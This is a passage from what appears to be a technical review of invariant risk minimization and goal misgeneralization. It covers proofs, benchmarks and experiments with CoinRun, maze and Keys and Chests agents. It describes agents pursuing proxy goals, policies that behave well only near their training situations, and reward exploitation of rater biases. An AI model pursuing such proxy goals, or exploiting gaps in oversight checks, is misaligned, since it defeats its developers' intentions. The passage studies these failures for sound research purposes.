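$$0\ \le\ R(1-g/L)\ \le\ R(1)-\frac{g^2}{2L}$$

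$$\text{so}\quad g^2\ \le\ 2L\,R(1)$$

Yoshida and Slavakis prove this bound in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the error is close to zero in every environment, so is the penalty, whatever features the system uses. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains this intuitively. The relation between a label and itself is the same in every environment, so any output that closely matches the label looks invariant.

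Noisy labels don't necessarily prevent this. In the coloured-digits task, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so no predictor can come close to zero error on fresh examples. But developers compute the penalty on the training examples, and an *overparameterized model* has enough capacity for *interpolation*, which means fitting every training example correctly, including those with flipped labels. Such a model could rely on colour for most examples and memorize the exceptions, and its error and penalty would both be near zero in every environment.

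For ordinary accuracy, interpolation often does little harm. Large networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well on new data from the same source, which researchers call benign overfitting. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that invariance can be different. They studied linear classifiers with two training environments, in which an input $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ follows

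$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big)$$

The direction $\mu_c$ carries the invariant signal, and the perpendicular direction $\mu_s$ carries the proxy. The proxy's strength $\theta$ varies by environment and equals 1 in the first one. A classifier's *robust error* is its highest error rate over all values of $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1, including negative values, which reverse the proxy.

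For any two samples of more than 65 examples each, and with some restrictions on the second environment, the theorem states that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which all of the following hold, each with at least 99% probability:

- A two-stage procedure that does not interpolate finds a classifier whose robust error is below any chosen target.
- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data perfectly.
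- Any learned classifier that separates the training data by a margin has a robust error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

The margin can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is fixed and positive. Wald and colleagues require one to exclude good classifiers that interpolate only because special cases were added for the examples they got wrong.

In the theorem's setting, a classifier that points exactly along $\mu_c$ is invariant and also fits all the training data, so invariance and interpolation are compatible. But the data do not contain enough information for any procedure to tell this classifier apart from the others that fit.

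The reason is easiest to see when the proxy is useless in the second environment ($\theta=0$). In a space with very many dimensions, each training example's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise of all the others. The examples are the learner's only source of information about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, so its classifier is in effect a weighted sum of them, each multiplied by its label. The proxy enters this sum only through the examples from the first environment, in proportion to their total weight. To be invariant, the classifier would need that total to be close to zero. But it fits an example by a margin mostly through that example's own noise, which requires giving the example a positive weight. The total is therefore positive, and the classifier relies on the proxy. If the proxy's signal is sufficiently stronger than the invariant one, then when the proxy's correlation with the label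 is reversed at a certain strength, the two signals cancel and accuracy falls to chance.

The proof of this result requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to the square of the number of examples, and generally a proxy signal well above the invariant one. It also restricts the second environment. With 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, $\theta$ must be above about $-0.04$ even at the largest margin the theorem allows, so the theorem covers a second environment where the proxy is useless but not one where it is clearly reversed. By the theorem's formula, this restriction disappears when the first environment has roughly 4,600 times as many examples as the second, again at the largest margin. A few examples of the proxy failing completely may therefore not be enough to stop a model that fits all its training data from following the proxy.

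Simulations suggest that the problem begins at far fewer dimensions than the proof requires. Wald and colleagues tested IRM and four other methods designed for robustness across environments, using 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another where the proxy was useless. In low dimensions, these methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Past roughly a hundred dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRM performed almost the same as ordinary training. A further proof helps explain why. For linear models and data that a classifier can separate, IRMv1 with a vanishing penalty on large weights converges to the classifier with the largest margin. The invariance penalty therefore doesn't steer training towards a small-margin classifier that the theorem might not cover.

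The experiment on photographs used the Waterbirds data set, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Wald and colleagues took features from a fixed, pretrained network, randomly expanded them into between 50 and 2,500 features, and trained a linear classifier on them. Instead of IRM's penalty, they used one based on the gap between how often the classifier missed waterbirds on each background. The penalty narrowed this gap until the number of features reached about 1,000. At that point the classifier began to fit all 4,795 training images, and the penalty no longer had any effect.

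Their two-stage remedy applies the invariance constraint to a model with too few parameters to fit every training example. The first stage fits a separate classifier to half the data from each environment. The second stage uses the other half to choose only the two weights for combining these classifiers, so that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. Suppose the proxy has strength 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. With enough data, the separate classifiers point along $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. Twice the second minus the first is $\mu_c$ alone. On Waterbirds, adding the penalty in the second stage reduced the gap between backgrounds by a modest amount, about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features and even when the first-stage classifiers had fitted all their training data.

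Data held out from the same environments can expose memorization, because a model that memorized its exceptions will make errors on new ones. But such data would not expose the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, because nearly all the held-out examples would also lie inside the balls.

### A test of scale only

Full IRM compares the shared classifier with every alternative, while the practical penalty uses a gradient that tests only a change of scale. Arjovsky and colleagues chose a gradient because a more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and the best one for each environment, fails in two cases. If the representation shrinks a varying feature without removing it, the best classifiers compensate with larger weights, so the distance does not fall towards zero as the feature fades, and then drops suddenly once it is gone. If the representation makes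 the feature very large, the distance approaches zero although the feature is still in use. A gradient penalty avoids both problems and is still used today. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, applies it to text classification and varies the strength of misleading correlations across the training environments.

Kamath and colleagues showed how the simplification can fail, using a two-bit version of the coloured-digits task. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The bit $X_1$ stands for shape and disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The bit $X_2$ stands for colour and disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, which depends on the environment. They trained on two environments, both with $\alpha=0.1$, one with $\beta=0.2$ and the other with $\beta=0.25$. The table gives the errors, measured as half the squared difference between prediction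 and label.

| Colour disagrees with label | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Scale test only | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% (new) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The predictor trained with full IRM ignores colour and has the same error in every environment. The predictor trained with the scale test relies on colour even more than one from ordinary training, and it does worse when the colours reverse.

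Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out why. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, with $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$, which are the average products of shape and colour with the label. The gradient is zero in an environment when

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab=w_1a+w_2b$$

Two environments with different values of $b$ can both satisfy this only if $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the invariant predictor or one that always answers zero. The other is

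$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are 0.625 on shape and 0.33 on colour. This solution does not depend on $b$, so it passes the scale test in every environment, however reliable colour is there, and adding environments cannot make it fail.

More environments can still help by raising the error that comes from relying on the proxy, as they would in ordinary training. Among the predictors that pass, training selects the one with the lowest average error. The mixed predictor has the lowest error only if colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time on average. If that average is between 29% and 71%, training selects the invariant predictor. By contrast, raising the weight of the invariance penalty from zero moves the solution smoothly from that of ordinary training to the mixed predictor, which relies more on colour.

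The damage in this example is limited because shape is the stronger signal, so all three trained predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence. The mixed solution also exists only if shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). Shape was wrong 25% of the time in the original coloured-digits task, so this failure could not occur there. This makes IRM's success on that task weaker evidence for the method than it seemed. The formulas imply that when shape is almost perfect, the mixed predictor wins only if colour is wrong less than about three times as often as shape. This particular failure therefore disappears when the invariant feature is perfect.

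Kamath and colleagues trained small neural networks on images of coloured digits, repeating each experiment 100 times with random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 easily beat ordinary training. With the less noisy labels of the example above, the two methods did about equally well, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse with a perfect optimizer. The failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately.

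Kamath and colleagues also noticed that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned IRM on this task partly by its performance in the test environment, while choosing the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues instead chose the IRMv1 network that best met its own training objective, it did notably worse in the test than always predicting zero. Developers who don't know how the proxy will fail can't tune on the test environment, because they don't have one.

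Requiring exact invariance doesn't solve the problem in practice either. In a finite sample, even an invariant feature will have slightly different correlations in different environments. In one example, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour by half a percentage point or less, and only the predictor that always outputs zero met the exact scale test. Any usable check therefore has to tolerate small violations, and the predictor with the balls produces only a small one.

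Even the full principle can select a poor predictor when several are invariant, because a fixed relation between a feature and the label doesn't guarantee constant performance. In another of their examples, two features each have a fixed relation to the label, but one is informative more often in some environments than in others. A predictor based on that feature can have the lower error in every training environment and still do no better than always predicting zero in the worst new environment.

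### An attempt to repair the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis tried to make the penalty harder to satisfy by accident. They replaced the squared average gradient in each environment with the average of the squared gradients of individual examples. This quantity is never smaller, and opposite gradients can no longer cancel in it. It also lets them combine environments with weights that may be negative, which simulates data beyond the range of the training environments. One version penalizes the worst such combination, and another adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

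On small simulated problems, the worst-case version cut the error in the weights on causal variables by up to 72% compared with IRMv1. The reduction was smallest, at 29%, when the two training environments were most alike. On coloured digits, with a network of 11.7 million parameters, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy, IRMv1 64.7% and the variance version 68.1%. A near-zero penalty was a poor guide to which network had learned the better rule. During the last 50 rounds of training, IRMv1's penalty was near zero and the new versions' penalties stayed higher, yet the networks trained with IRMv1 did worse in the test.

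These results also count against reading Wald and colleagues too pessimistically, because a network that can fit all its training data will not necessarily do so. A network with far more parameters than training images did not arrive at the same solution as ordinary training, presumably because a penalty weight of a million kept it from fitting the noisy labels. However, Yoshida and Slavakis used data from the test environment to help choose the coloured-digit models. They did not do this on two other image sets, one of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings and the other of images from four different sources. On those sets, the variance version was within about a percentage point of ordinary training.

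The repair also cannot work once a model fits every training example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero, so any weighted sum of the squared gradients is zero, even if some weights are negative, and there is no penalty.

### From labels to rewards

None of these works studies agents' goals, so what follows is an inference. The natural counterpart of error is *regret*, the highest total reward attainable in an environment minus the total reward the policy gets there. Like error, regret cannot be negative. If it also changes smoothly as the policy changes, the two-line argument above applies unchanged, and a gradient penalty must be close to zero in any environment where the agent earns nearly the maximum reward.

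Suppose that pursuing either of two goals would earn within some small amount $\delta$ of the best return in every training environment. The returns of the two policies then differ by at most $\delta$ in each environment. Once an agent earns near-maximal reward in all its training environments, neither the reward nor an invariance penalty computed from it separates the goals that would earn that reward. The penalty can influence which goal the agent learns while the agent is still losing reward somewhere, but it has almost nothing left to measure by the end of successful training.

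The two-stage remedy may help agents less than it helps the classifiers of Wald and colleagues. A classifier that memorized noisy labels will make errors on held-out examples, which the remedy can use, but an agent trained with a correct reward may not have memorized anything. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand end would also collect the coin in new levels if the coin was still at that end, so it would have no regret on held-out levels of the same kind.

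The construction with the balls also has a counterpart, a policy that goes for the coin in situations resembling its training levels and runs to the right in all others. This policy would earn full reward in training even if the levels put the coin in random places. Language models that behave well only in some contexts, discussed later, may be a practical example.

The inference is weakest for tasks where agents still earn much less than the best attainable return. Some of the missing reward may be due to pursuing the proxy, and further training could still reduce this shortfall.

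## Do results about classifiers apply to the goals of agents?

Results about classifiers apply only partly to the goals of agents. Much of the theory concerns noisy labels, where a proxy can improve predictions even if the model has learned the intended feature perfectly. If an agent's reward is correct, a proxy may never offer this advantage. But a reward gives an agent less information about the intended goal than a label gives a classifier about the right answer, because many different goals can explain the same rewarded behaviour.

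### When ordinary training is enough

Let $p_e$ be the share of training that takes place in environment $e$, $J_e(\pi)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ there, and $J_e^*$ the best attainable return. Maximizing the average return, as ordinary training does, amounts to minimizing the average regret:

$$\sum_e p_e\,\big(J_e^*-J_e(\pi)\big)$$

If the reward is correct and the agent can observe everything the intended goal depends on, a single policy can have zero regret in every environment. Any policy with the best average reward must then have zero regret in each of them. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is worth 10, and 2% of levels put it where an agent running to the right will miss it. An agent that always runs right loses an average of 0.2 per level and gains nothing extra elsewhere. Ordinary training, if fully optimized, would therefore eliminate this proxy without any invariance penalty.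 Real training may stop earlier, though, and 0.2 out of 10 is a weak incentive.

The coloured-digits task was different because its designers chose the colours after flipping some of the labels, so colour, unlike shape, helped to predict the errors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* did the same with text, flipping 20% of the labels before inserting misleading words so that the real signal would not dominate. As the noise increased, ordinary training relied more on the inserted words, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) was largely unaffected.

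Noise in a reward has this effect only when the agent can observe something that predicts the errors. If a grader's errors are random and unrelated to anything the agent does, they average out, and the intended policy still has the highest expected reward. But suppose some groups of raters give long answers too much credit and others do not. Length then earns extra reward on average, but the amount varies between groups, so an invariance penalty might help. If all raters share the bias, length looks invariant and the penalty cannot detect the problem.

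A proxy can also be useful when part of the goal is hidden. If walls conceal the coin and it is usually on the right, an agent that pursues the coin should look there first. It will behave just like an agent that pursues the right-hand end until it reaches that end and finds no coin. To distinguish these two goals, an environment must therefore give the agent time to turn back.

Experiments with biographies suggest that ordinary training relies less on a proxy when the intended feature is clearer. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, again with added label noise, this time 25%. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and always contradicted it in the test. For the five most similar pairs of professions, such as attorney and paralegal, ordinary training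 averaged 28.3% accuracy and IRM 72.3%. For the five least similar pairs, such as DJ and nurse, the averages were 58.4% and 85.3%. Ordinary training did much better on these easier pairs, but 58.4% is still poor for a choice between two options.

Even with noisy labels, a good distinguishing environment can close much of the gap between a method's worst and typical accuracy. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a coloured-digits environment in which the correlation between colour and label was mostly reversed brought the standard methods' worst accuracy close to their typical accuracy. Adding another environment with the usual correlation instead left a large gap.

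### Shorts and ice cream

Alignment researchers have argued that diverse data alone will not remove causal confusion, meaning mistakes about what causes what. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days. A model that sees clothing and purchases but not the weather will use shorts to predict ice cream.

Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 10% of the time under cloud. Then 74% of the people in shorts buy ice cream in a town where 80% of them are in sunshine, and 26% do in a town where only 20% of them are. Given equal amounts of data from both towns, ordinary training converges on 50%, which is wrong in each. More data from the same towns only makes the estimate more precise. Data from other towns moves the average but does not make it right for any one town, even one in the training data.

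If the model also saw the name of the town, it could learn both percentages, but it would have no basis for predicting the percentage in a third town. It also would not learn that handing out shorts does little to sell ice cream. IRM would discard shorts as a predictor because the relation between shorts and ice cream differs between towns.

The broader argument concerns large models, which developers train largely by minimizing average error on fixed data. This data often omits the causes of what it describes, so misleading correlations reduce the error and the models learn them. When people use the models to act, the actions create new situations in which the correlations no longer hold. A model whose representation of its goal depends on such a correlation could then misgeneralize its goal.

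The researchers who made this argument also listed objections to it. A correct causal account may be the simplest explanation of enough data, so a large model might find it anyway. They call this speculative but do not dismiss it. The training data might also become broad enough to cover everything that happens in use, though they think this unlikely for tasks that people cannot do themselves. Developers could keep training a model after release. The researchers reply that this may work for prediction but may be too slow if the model's own actions suddenly change its situation. They are least certain whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows the first, can correct confusions the model has already learned. Critics add that the training text discusses causes at length, and that people too learn most of their science by reading.

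The argument is right about the two towns. It is weaker for language models, because text about a town often mentions the season or the weather, and a cause the model can infer is no longer hidden. The argument also needs a further step to get from predictions to goals, since a model can expect shorts and ice cream to go together without pursuing either.

### Which solution does training find?

Apart from the result on interpolation, the negative theorems mostly show that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. Which solution training finds depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the question of which solutions training favours as one of the field's organizing questions and stresses that existing answers hold only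 under particular assumptions.

The optimistic case is that elaborate solutions are hard to learn. The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed has to store the location of every training environment. Similarly, a policy of running right except in listed cases needs a longer list for each new kind of exception, while a policy of going to the coin needs no list. If training favours compact solutions, enough varied exceptions should eventually make the intended goal easier to learn.

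A bias towards simplicity can also be a reason for pessimism. Running to the right is simpler than recognizing a coin, so the bias favours the proxy as long as few training levels place the coin elsewhere. The goals a network can represent compactly may also differ from those people find simple, and the intended goal may be complicated by any standard.

A small linear model shows how both can be right. When gradient descent starts from zero and minimizes squared error in a linear model with many exact solutions, it converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Let the intended feature have size 1 and the proxy size 3, both always agreeing with a label of $\pm1$ in training. The learned weights are then 0.1 for the intended feature and 0.3 for the proxy. The proxy supplies $0.3\times3=0.9$ of the output and the intended feature 0.1, only because the proxy is larger. When the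 proxy reverses, the output for a positive example is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, which has the wrong sign.

A single counterexample in training would fix this, because the weights would have to satisfy both $w_1+3w_2=1$ and $w_1-3w_2=1$, which forces the proxy's weight $w_2$ to zero. One counterexample is no longer enough if every example also has a private feature of size 10, which stands for the details that let a large model memorize it. The model can then fit a counterexample mostly through that example's private feature and keep using the proxy. To get new reversed examples right, the model needs 17 counterexamples among 100 training examples, or 22 among 1,000. The required share falls from 17% to about 2%. This is encouraging for large training runs, although a real network may behave differently.

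The number of counterexamples needed also depends on the size of the proxy. If the size is 2 instead of 3, 14 counterexamples in 100 are enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) similarly reports that when the misleading feature was weaker, counterexamples had to be rarer to produce the same level of failure.

### What could serve as environments for a large model?

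Ordinary training can use varied data without knowing where each example came from, but IRM needs each example labeled with its environment. For medical images, the hospital is an obvious label. For a large model's text, developers could use the website, date or language, and for code, the repository or the hardware it must run on. When they train the model to carry out tasks, they could use the type of task, the simulator, the available tools or the grader.

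Environments defined by convenient labels may not separate the proxy from the intended feature. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when they treated genres of text as environments. It did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, which again requires knowing the bias in advance.

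Websites also differ in many ways at once. What counts as a good answer may differ between a programming forum and a forum for patients, and IRM would then penalize the relation that developers want the model to learn. For agents, the grader looks like a better environment label. If several graders assess the same tasks, habits that exploit the quirks of one grader should score lower with the others, while the intended behaviour should score well with all of them. Using several graders would not help with mistakes that they all share.

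Some methods don't need environment labels. One trains a model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. That can work for a classifier that fails on unusual cases, but an agent that already earns full reward in training has no failed examples to give more weight to.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Developers often have to infer a reward function, either from people's demonstrations and judgements or, when they want to know an agent's goal, from the agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. Behaviour never determines a single reward function. This ambiguity is called *partial identifiability*, and it is only sometimes a problem.

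Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless, since it does not change which policy is best. So is *potential shaping*, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the bonus for entering each state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects.

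Other ambiguities are harmless only while the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same as in training. For example, a lever might open door A or door B with equal probability, with a true reward of 5 for either door. A reward of 480 for A and −470 for B has the same average, so an agent with that reward would pull the lever just as often. If door A later opens 60% of the time, the average true reward is still 5, but the average of the other reward rises to 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, any average reward for that action is possible under some reward function that fits the training behaviour perfectly.

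The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. It also covers only data from policies, and people who compared individual outcomes would soon reveal whether they valued door A above door B. Finally, the smaller the change in probabilities, the more extreme the rewards have to be, so a learner with an inductive bias towards moderate rewards would avoid the worst cases.

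The failure in CoinRun comes from situations that never arose in training. No training level had a right-hand end without a coin, so the training data did not constrain the reward for reaching one. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

Varied environments reduce these ambiguities. In the lever example, behaviour that revealed the average reward at both 50% and 60% would give two equations for two unknown rewards, whose only solution is 5 for each door. Three doors would require three suitably different environments, much as each environment in the linear theorem removed one degree of freedom. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest learning rewards from several environments, and Amin and Singh studied how to choose the environments,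 as a later section explains.

### Evidence from real networks

The best-known comparison of invariance methods with ordinary training is DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested ordinary training and eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They repeatedly held out one environment for testing and trained on the others, using the same search over settings for every method. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

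| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The best of the nine methods averaged 67.2% accuracy, barely above ordinary training, when the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments. IRM had a large advantage on coloured digits only when they used data from the test environment. The result is more convincing because Lopez-Paz was one of IRM's inventors.

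Later methods have done somewhat better. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for a newer method. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports 88.4% for its own method and 86.7% for ordinary training, but it used data from the test environment to choose the settings. Its method also did not significantly improve accuracy on artificial datasets such as coloured digits.

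These benchmarks may be a poor test of reliance on proxies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, except with coloured digits, the environments changed how the images looked but probably not how they related to labels. For example, a sketch of a dog is harder to recognize after training on photographs, but no proxy has reversed its relation to the label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) made a more general criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate before a shift are also more accurate after it. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on misleading features, and show that this pattern should disappear under those conditions. Its presence therefore suggests that a benchmark cannot show the benefit of removing such features.

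Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case of the kind these benchmarks miss. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated.

Averages can hide such failures even within the standard benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets and found groups of similar examples, sometimes more than half of a test set, where the usual pattern reversed and the models that were more accurate before the shift were less accurate after it.

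Scale has not clearly solved the problem either. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had seemed to generalize well from photographs to drawings and other renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed the renditions from a large training set, leaving 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on these alone did much worse on renditions, so the original model's success came largely from having seen similar images. This supports varied training, since including the right kind of data worked, but it gives little reason to expect success on kinds of data that developers leave out.

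IRM does well when experimenters design the environments to expose the proxy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* created a misleading correlation in three ways in each of three text datasets. After the correlation reversed, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. While the correlation still held, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate because it ignored a useful cue.

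The advantage shrank when the cue had a meaning of its own. The experimenters inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With a moderate penalty, IRM raised accuracy after the shift from 73.9% to only 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

In all these text experiments, the trainable part was a single linear layer on top of a fixed network. With 768 inputs and, in the nine main cases, at least 70,000 training examples, the layer could not memorize the data. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models trained in full, where memorization can make the penalty vanish. The clearest lesson from the benchmarks for agents is that a high average score on new levels cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a proxy unless the proxy fails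 in some of those levels.

### A correct model of the world is not yet a correct goal

Richens and Everitt (2024) also prove a strong positive result about varied environments in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In their setting, a causal model describes which variables affect which, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. The model becomes exact as regret goes to zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

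The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an AI system decides whether to treat patients, and researchers know the *utility function*, which scores every outcome. They know that treating a healthy patient lowers utility by 2 units, but not how much treatment raises it for patients who have received a certain drug. They tell the agent that each patient has received the drug with probability $p$ and is otherwise healthy, then vary $p$. If the agent starts treating patients when $p$ rises to $0.25$, the gain $x$ must satisfy $0.25x=0.75\times2$, so $x=6$. Except in rare coincidental cases, repeating this with many interventions reveals the causal relations among all the variables that affect utility.

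The theorem requires a very large set of shifts, including interventions on every variable. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the agent's decisions do not change the environment. CoinRun does not meet the last condition, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent can choose optimally for immediate results without learning the probabilities of its actions' effects on the world.

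This doesn't settle which goal the agent has, because the theorem takes the utility function as given, and the proof would be the same for a proxy. An agent that reached the right-hand end under every possible shift would also need a causal model of whatever affects whether it gets there. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* objective defined on the same variables. They present this as a possible explanation of general competence, but it means the same knowledge is equally useful for pursuing the intended goal or the proxy. For example, an agent could know where the coin is and that touching it earns 10, but still run to the wall.

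Low regret on the *intended* utility across all those shifts would be strong evidence that the agent has the intended goal, because some of the shifts would move the coin. But the theorem assumes low regret and derives the causal model from it. Developers would still have to achieve low regret through training, then check for it in environments where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior.

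## How much variety has been enough for game-playing agents?

In simple games, most of an agent's goal misgeneralization has been corrected by including a few percent of training levels where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Training on a hundred thousand levels without this kind of variety did not correct it. Agents trained on equally ambiguous levels have also learned different proxies, depending on which features were easiest to learn and what the agent had learned first.

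### More levels, or different ones

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally in deep reinforcement learning, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. They trained each CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. They also trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested all the agents with the coin always in a random place. Agents trained with random placement 2% of the time ran past the coin to the end of the level roughly a third as often as the original agents, and those trained with higher rates did so even less.

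Even the weak incentive from 2% of levels therefore changed most of the behaviour. Such a small share may not always be enough, since *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that ordinary training can leave the proxy goal in place when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They drew training levels from a pool of nearly 100 million, a thousand times as many as in the original, and the agents still learned to run to the end. When the coin was in the middle of the level, these agents scored almost the same whether it was visible or invisible, so they must have been reaching it by accident. But when the training levels placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the agents learned to collect it anywhere in the level, even far outside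 that range. The coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of those training levels, a much larger share than 2%, though its position varied only within a narrow range.

"Reach the end" only roughly describes what the original agent learned. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The same training had taught the critic to value the wall and the actor to move right. An agent could therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the correct goal.

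*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin. If so, the agent failed to detect the coin, rather than detecting it and preferring the wall. Nothing in its training had required it to detect coins.

### A wider region for the cheese

In a second game, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, and made the region larger for each new agent.

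Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the agent trained with the cheese inside a region of five by five squares, which covers 4% of the largest, 25 by 25 mazes. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Modestly widening the region had therefore produced an agent that usually went for the cheese, but it had not removed the agent's tendency to head for the corner.

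Using three distances, Mini and colleagues predicted which way the agent would go in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line to the point where the routes split, even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This resembles the failure described in the theory of invariance, in which a policy follows the intended goal near the training situations and the proxy further away.

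Unlike Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent, this agent represented the object it was rewarded for reaching. In one layer of its network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Raising just one of that layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. Varying the cheese's position during training seems to have led the agent to learn to locate it, though the two agents also differed in other ways.

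### Proxies that are useful in training

In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly in training. In Keys and Chests, the proxy is collecting keys, which is a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and it receives reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy.

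Koch and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes where keys outnumbered chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in a corner of the screen. Pursuing keys may have been easier to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. The varied layouts of the training mazes taught the agent to find its way around, but those mazes always had more chests than keys, so it never had a reason to stop collecting keys.

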